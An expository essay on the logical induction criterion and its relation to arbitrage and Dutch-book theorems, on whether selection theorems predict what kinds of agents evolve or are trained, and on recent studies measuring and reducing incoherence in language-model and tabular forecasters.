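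A trader is a rule that produces a strategy for each day, and the strategy turns the history of prices, including that day's, into purchases and sales. A trader is efficient if it can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its accumulated cash and shares have a value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

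Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked less than five dollars by then. From that day on, the trader has gained 50 cents per share in every plausible world, and its total gain grows without limit as it keeps buying.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, although neither A nor B is. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first, A and B are both false in some plausible world, where the trader loses the $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of them is true in every remaining plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader's profit is at least $5. The trader exploits the market only if it can keep buying at such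 prices.

### Sentences about their own price

Because the prices are computable, arithmetic can express sentences about them, including "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". A share of this sentence is worth a dollar if its price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would therefore gain at every price, so no market could satisfy the criterion.

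Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring the number of shares a trader buys to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader may buy ten shares at 45 cents and sell ten at 55, but it must then trade none at some price in between, and the market can set that price. In effect, traders have access to prices only with finite precision.

If there is one such sentence for each day, the prices of these sentences, each taken on its own day, converge to 50 cents. With a threshold of 80 cents, they converge to 80 cents. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

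### An algorithm that meets the criterion

The paper proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm starts from a list of all efficient traders. No general method determines whether a program will always finish in polynomial time, so the algorithm builds the list by pairing every program with every polynomial, which sets the program's time limit. A program that has not produced a valid strategy within its limit makes no trade that day.

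The algorithm next merges the traders into a single firm without letting any of them bankrupt it. It can hold a trader to a budget of b dollars by scaling down its trades whenever they could lose more than that in a plausible world. The budget a successful trader will need isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-number budget. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), and trader k starts on day k. The whole firm can therefore lose at most the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is two dollars. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The firm would own a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and could lose at most two dollars on the rest, so it would also exploit the market.

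The last step is to find prices at which the firm cannot gain. Suppose a rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The firm's trades are continuous in the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make money in any world. On day n, the algorithm approximates such prices by searching through rational prices until it finds some at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars. The firm's total gain over all days is then at most one dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

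### What the criterion guarantees

To prove that a logical inductor's prices have some property, one describes a trader that would get rich if the prices lacked it. The traders below act abruptly when a price crosses a threshold, but the formal proofs use continuous versions.

Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, for a gain of at least 20 cents a round. It would never hold more than one share, so its losses would be bounded. The price of every sentence must therefore converge. Without the one-share limit, a trader that bought 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the next and then 1,000 could profit in every round and still have unbounded possible losses.

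The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.90, a trader could wait until the deductive process had published it and then buy a share every day for a gain of 10 cents each. If a refuted sentence kept a positive price, a trader could sell it every day. Suppose A and B provably exclude each other, and the prices of A, B and "A or B" settle at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70. A trader could then repeat the bet on the two horses every day by buying A and B and selling "A or B". Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that ruling out these failures is enough to make the limiting prices a probability measure on the worlds consistent with the theory.

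Another guarantee, non-dogmatism, is that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price sank towards 0. A trader with one dollar could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. Because the deductive process never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader's plausible worth would have no upper limit, so the limiting price must be greater than 0. A similar argument shows that it must be less than 1. The trader never collects a payout, because the deductive process never proves or refutes the sentence.

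*Logical Induction* proves a property called provability induction. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. This is stronger than being right about every theorem eventually, which a reasoner could achieve by pricing every sentence at 0 and raising the price to 1 when a proof appeared.

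For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. The nth sentence says that the program outputs one of these numbers on input n. This is easy to write down, but checking it by running the program may take far longer than n days. If the price of the nth sentence on day n were below 0.90 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make more than 10 cents and repeat the trade with a later sentence. From some day on, the market must therefore price the nth sentence above 0.90 on day n, even if its proof comes much later. The day-n prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" must also eventually add up to nearly 1, even if nobody can yet say which is true.

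A logical inductor also gives sensible prices to sentences about the digits of pi. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit, far too distant to compute by day n, is a 7. If no efficient method can pick out a subsequence of these sentences in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, then the nth sentence's price on day n converges to 0.10, a price that coherence ruled out.

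### Comparison with the absence of arbitrage

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker form of the no-Dutch-book condition. In one respect it is closer to the absence of arbitrage, because in the long run it rules out free tickets on anything that might be true. The trader in the non-dogmatism argument makes its paper gains on tickets that are nearly free, and it needs only one plausible world in which they pay. So in the limit, every sentence that the theory does not refute has a positive price, just as a pricing measure gives positive weight to every outcome that counts as possible. The parallel does not extend to individual worlds, which, like the points a dart can hit, are too numerous for each to have positive weight.

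Otherwise the criterion is far more lenient. In finance, a single arbitrage violates the condition, however hard it would be to find, whereas a logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in one day. The algorithm's prices allow arbitrage each day, because it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, which leaves infinitely many theorems free to anyone who can prove them. But no efficient trader can use these arbitrages to make unlimited gains at limited risk.

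The requirement that a trader's possible losses be bounded resembles the finite credit line that Delbaen and Schachermayer impose in continuous trading. The definition of exploitation gives a dollar the same value in every world.

The theorem in finance also holds in both directions, and it applies to the market's current prices. With logical induction, prices form a probability measure only in the limit, and the converse fails because prices can be coherent and still violate the criterion.

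### Constant prices

The limiting prices of a logical inductor show this. Suppose someone somehow obtained them and posted them every day from the start. The prices would be coherent and every theorem would have a price of 1, but an efficient trader could still exploit them.

The trader uses a family of undecidable sentences arranged in levels. Level m has 2^m sentences, exactly one of which is true. For example, each could give a different possibility for the first m digits of an endless string of zeros and ones about which the axioms imply nothing. The prices at each level add up to 1, so at least one sentence at level 10 costs no more than 1/1024 of a dollar. Each day the trader sells what it holds and spends a dollar on the next sentence, working through the levels in order. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never has more than a dollar at risk. When it reaches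 the cheap sentence at level 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which all pay out in some plausible world. The possible gain grows without limit at higher levels. If prices moved, the trader might have to sell for less than it paid, and such losses could add up.

Some critics conclude that the criterion is too strong, since it rejects the probabilities that a logical inductor is approaching. They have suggested ignoring gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. Another suggestion is to require that the trader's wealth in some world rise towards infinity and stay high, because in any one world this trader's wealth only spikes occasionally. The second change probably does not help. A trader could instead buy and hold shares in longer and longer conjunctions, halving its spending each time and choosing conjunctions whose prices fall at least as fast as its spending.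 If all of them were true, its wealth would grow without limit and stay high.

Defenders of the weaker criterion reply that constant prices meet it only because someone has fitted them in advance to one particular deductive process. A method of reasoning should work whatever theorems arrive, so one can call it universal if it meets a criterion for every deductive process. The defenders report that any method that meets the weaker criterion universally also meets the original one universally. If so, relaxing the criterion would admit prices that rely on foreknowledge but no new way of learning. This theorem deserves some caution, because they stated it from memory and had not published a proof. Even without it, the example seems more odd than damaging, because the criterion is about how prices respond to new theorems and constant prices do not respond to anything.

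### No deadline for being right

The lack of any useful time limit is a more serious problem. Suppose there were a computable deadline by which the price of any theorem had to rise above a given level below 1, and stay there. One could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof, and succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. The second looks for a level below 1 that the price does not exceed on some day after the deadline for that level. It succeeds if the sentence is not a theorem, because non-dogmatism then keeps the limiting price below 1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no such deadline exists for any logical inductor.

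Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that are computable only in the limit useless to finite reasoners. They do not discuss logical induction, but their complaint applies here too. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually have some idea how fast their estimates converge. A logical inductor produces definite prices every day. Provability induction concerns the price on day n, not only the final price, but it does not specify how large n must be before the price is any good.

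Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that an AI agent dealing with an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to assign a probability to "the other program will cooperate" before it has a proof either way. The logical induction criterion would make these probabilities reasonable in the long run, over many such sentences. It guarantees nothing about the first program the agent meets, because a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days.

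Non-dogmatism also has a drawback. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 for ever. For any particular search for a contradiction, though, the price of the claim that it will fail does approach 1. Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim should become certain of the claim. A logical inductor does not satisfy this condition. But Mercier and colleagues show that adding it forces the probability of every arithmetical sentence to be 1 if the sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 if it is false. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them.

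The algorithm is also very slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set one day's prices, it checks candidate lists of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm wants to trade, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional sentence. It also cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. Polynomial time is not essential to the definition, which could admit only traders that run in, say, quadratic time. The prices would then take less computing, but they would not reflect any pattern that takes longer to find.

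## Whether the theorem predicts what selection produces

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, wants to know what kinds of agent evolution, AI training and competition for profit are likely to produce. He uses the term "selection theorem" for any result that helps answer this question. His candidates include the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, Dutch book theorems and several results from decision theory. He thinks they all point to the same kind of agent, one that assigns probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. He has also suggested logical inductors as a candidate, without working out the details.

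Wentworth's argument relies on dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. An agent whose prices allow arbitrage could do better by refusing the losing trades, so its strategy is dominated. A process that rewards what the agent is losing, such as money or food, should then favour the better strategy. Wentworth adds that the process must be able to find that strategy, and that something in the setting must play the part of the bets. Markets easily meet this last condition, but bacteria don't quote odds, so anyone who applies the theorem to them must first decide what counts as a bet and what the bacterium gives up to make it.

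The theorem does not model a selection process. Its only inputs are prices and payoffs, so it cannot show how fast an exploitable agent loses money or whether the loss matters.

### Losses that nobody collects

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines a similar argument about advanced AI systems. An exploitable agent loses nothing until someone exploits it. That person must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. If an agent has circular preferences over a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Chance events can lead an agent through the same losing trades, but this gives it a reason to avoid only the losses it is likely to meet.

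Even real losses may not affect survival. On a board of three directors, different majorities may prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each director's own preferences are consistent. In principle, a rival could charge the board to switch from Y to X, from X to Z, and from Z back to Y. Yet many companies in fiercely competitive industries let their boards decide by majority vote. Bales suggests that such exploitation is rarely a serious problem in practice, or that voting has advantages that outweigh it.

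Removing every inconsistency also takes effort, and a developer might protect a system more by using that effort to improve its reasoning about the stock market. People mostly lose money to others who know more, lie to them or have more bargaining power, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Bales still expects selection to make agents less exploitable, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible but much weaker than the claim that selection produces expected utility maximisers.

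Arbitrage-free prices also do not show how an agent works inside. A clerk who copies a coherent bookmaker's prices is as safe from a Dutch book as the bookmaker, though the clerk may have no opinion about the horses. Wentworth hopes that better selection theorems will help researchers find goals and world models inside trained systems, but he says the existing theorems only show that an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser.

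### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises the more basic objection that no theorem shows that agents must behave like expected utility maximisers to avoid dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from axioms about preferences, without reference to dominated strategies. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

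Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were exactly indifferent, the dollar would make her prefer the egg. With incomplete preferences, she could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she does not prefer the egg to the album.

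Part of the argument that followed was about terminology, since every theorem has assumptions and one can call the complete class theorem a coherence theorem as long as one states its assumptions. But the assumption matters for asset pricing too, because an agent with separate buying and selling prices can avoid a sure loss without settling on one set of weights. Bales suspects that there is a good exploitation argument for completeness, but finds none for continuity, another axiom of expected utility. An agent that would pay a penny to remove any risk of some disaster, however small the risk, violates continuity, and although this may waste money, it does not guarantee a loss.

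Wentworth had already given his own counterexample, a market that is impossible to exploit but does not behave like a single utility maximiser. He compares it to a committee whose members can each veto a change. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever it has, so nobody can take it through a series of swaps that ends where it began. In a market, the traders never agree to redistribute wealth among themselves, but the distribution affects what they will buy next. Two markets with the same total holdings can therefore respond differently to the same offer. Wentworth suggested that selection might favour a committee of utility maximisers over a single one, though he proved the underlying result only for choices without uncertainty.

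He and David Lorell later changed their minds, because the members of a committee can often do better by making binding agreements. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two trades the committee can make. One trade gives the first member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If each member has a veto, the committee refuses both trades. If the members agree in advance to give up their vetoes and accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain 1. A committee that accepts every trade that raises its members' total utility behaves like one utility maximiser.

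This answers Thornley only in part. An agent with incomplete preferences could follow the same plan, because it has no preference between accepting and refusing either trade taken separately. It has to stick to the plan, but it need not fix an exchange rate between its goals for choices the plan does not cover. Real committees and markets also cannot foresee every trade or enforce every agreement.

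### Which bettors end up rich

Some results do describe a selection process, but they don't depend on arbitrage. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler who makes a long series of independent bets, and can stake up to her whole wealth each time, maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth at each bet. With probability 1, this gives the highest long-run growth rate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. The Kelly stake is 20 per cent of wealth, which then grows by about 2 per cent a bet in the long run. A gambler who stakes half her wealth each time loses about 3 per cent a bet. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but leaves the gambler with nothing after the first tails. All three gamblers can have the same coherent belief about the coin, so a test for Dutch books would not distinguish them.

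In a market, the traders' bets also move the prices. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) consider a case where every trader has logarithmic utility and saves the same share of wealth. The price of a ticket is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.80 chance of rain each day, Ben thinks 0.40, and they start equally rich. A ticket on rain costs 0.60. If it rains, Ann's share of the wealth rises to two-thirds and the next ticket costs 0.67. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in Ann's and Ben's theories would reach the same numbers after seeing rain. Wentworth himself notes that such a market is an exception to his counterexample, because it behaves like a single Bayesian.

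If the true chance of rain is 0.70, almost all the wealth eventually goes to Ann, whose estimate is closer, and the price approaches 0.80. The market ends up as wrong as its best forecaster. When traders differ in patience as well, Blume and Easley rank them by a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − Σ p × log(p / trader's probability),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and p is each outcome's true probability. The discount factor measures patience, and the sum is the relative entropy, which is zero only if the trader's probabilities are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses almost everything. If Ann's discount factor is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.95, her index is −0.251 and his is −0.235. Ben's patience more than makes up for his worse forecasts, and the price of the ticket approaches 0.40.

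*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a more general version of this result, in which discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in a complete market, and attitudes to risk make no difference. This is consistent with the Kelly criterion because these traders also choose how much to save, and people with different attitudes to risk save differently. In incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can matter and the traders with more accurate beliefs may not win. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

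Ann and Ben are both coherent throughout, so coherence could not have predicted which of them would survive. These models also assume that every trader maximises expected utility, so they cannot explain why selection would produce such traders.

### Dutch books against language models

Training is a selection process, since it repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores better. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested how coherent the resulting models' forecasts are. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within certain limits. They used four ranges and their combinations, 14 events in all, and asked each question in a fresh session.

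The test treats each answer as the price of a ticket. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear constraints, then finds the stakes, totaling at most 1, that maximize a bettor's profit in the worst outcome. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last figure should equal the sum of the other two but is 0.0334 too high. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, sells a third of a ticket on the wide one, and gains 0.011 in every outcome. This gain also measures the distance from coherence, because any coherent set of probabilities must differ from at least one of the model's answers by at least 0.011.

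The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts. However, the Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. A model can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example if it is certain of something absurd. The test only detects sure losses, so it also misses tickets priced at zero on events that might happen.

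The correlation would be expected if training for accuracy also selects for coherence, but general ability could improve both. Training for accuracy should create some pressure towards coherence, because moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error in every outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this known result to partial forms of coherence. A scoring rule can therefore penalise incoherence even without a trader, but the penalty is tiny when the incoherence is small. In the example, raising the two lower probabilities by 0.011 each and reducing the highest by the same amount lowers the total squared error by 0.0004.

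There is also some direct evidence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to forecast real outcomes, and that the models' forecasts became more consistent even though the training did not target consistency. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty, since it can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. He warns that a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs and goals.

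Coherence also depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions. When they showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks together and added 16 questions about both at once, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Extra questions can never lower the bettor's best profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, and those with closer logical links still produced more incoherence. Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence about tenfold. A user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent and a user's general optimism had the largest effects, but even a mention of a phone battery at 70 per cent had an effect.

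Random variation explains little of this incoherence, since 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in a single prompt. The model can evidently answer related questions coherently when they appear together, but training has not made it do so across separate conversations.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy proves that even perfect training on next-word prediction can leave a model inconsistent across contexts. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts a claim and half from one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80 per cent of the time, and the second writes informally 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after an informal one. A trader can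 buy a ticket at 0.20, sell one at 0.80 and gain 0.60 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the inconsistency, because these probabilities correctly predict the text.

Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about the author in the training text, so the two prices apply to different questions there, but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim. On this account, the problem comes from using a good imitator of text as a source of answers, not from an error in the model's reasoning. The example is awkward for Wentworth's argument, because a selection process that works perfectly here produces an exploitable agent.

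Dragonevskiy then tested four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the typical incoherence was low enough to meet the condition set in advance for abandoning the project. But the average guaranteed profit between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same claim ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. The 7-billion-parameter model was also close to certain about nearly everything, which makes the low scores within a format less impressive.

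The next step was to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader. This trader could combine only two tickets at a time, either on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. Median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after fine-tuning on facts alone. However, in two of the four runs the model became coherent but less accurate. Some models that collapsed in this way gave every claim a probability of 0.50, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

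A further penalty for errors on known facts mostly prevented this. Over ten runs, the average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 after training on facts alone, and accuracy on new facts was slightly higher (0.848 against 0.832). Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard. With the new penalty but no trader, the profit between formats was 0.137, so the reduction in profit came from the trader. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard, but four later runs with adjusted settings were stable.

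The comparison runs are also evidence against the idea that selection for correct answers reliably produces coherence. Fine-tuning on facts alone raised accuracy from 0.553 to 0.832, but also raised average incoherence on chains of comparisons from 0.004 to 0.020. With the trader, that incoherence fell to 0.0015, although the trader had never bet on such chains.

### Coherence after new data

Forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current forecast equals the expected value of its forecast after new data. This is the martingale condition applied to predictions. If a model now gives rain a probability of 0.50 but the expected value of its updated forecast is 0.60, a bettor who knows how it updates can guarantee a profit. The largest sure loss, as a share of the model's initial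 wealth, is D/(1 + D), where D is the largest gap between the current and expected updated probabilities of any event. Here D is 0.10 and the loss is about 9 per cent.

Reason and colleagues compare models using an incoherence ratio, which is the square of the systematic shift in a model's forecasts divided by the variance of its updated forecasts. They tested statistical models and neural networks, but not language models, on tabular data and simulated problems. Accuracy and coherence were less closely linked than in the stock forecasts. On seven of eight datasets, the most accurate model was a version of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. Yet on every classification dataset, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.

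Incoherence also affected decisions about which data to collect next. Two formulas that always agree for a coherent model led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models was used. For one simple model, one of the formulas did worse than choosing data at random, while the other came close to exact Bayesian reasoning. But the harm from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was uncorrelated with its incoherence ratio. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet a disagreement did more than eight times as much harm for one as for the other. Selection for good decisions would therefore act strongly against some incoherent models and hardly at all against others.
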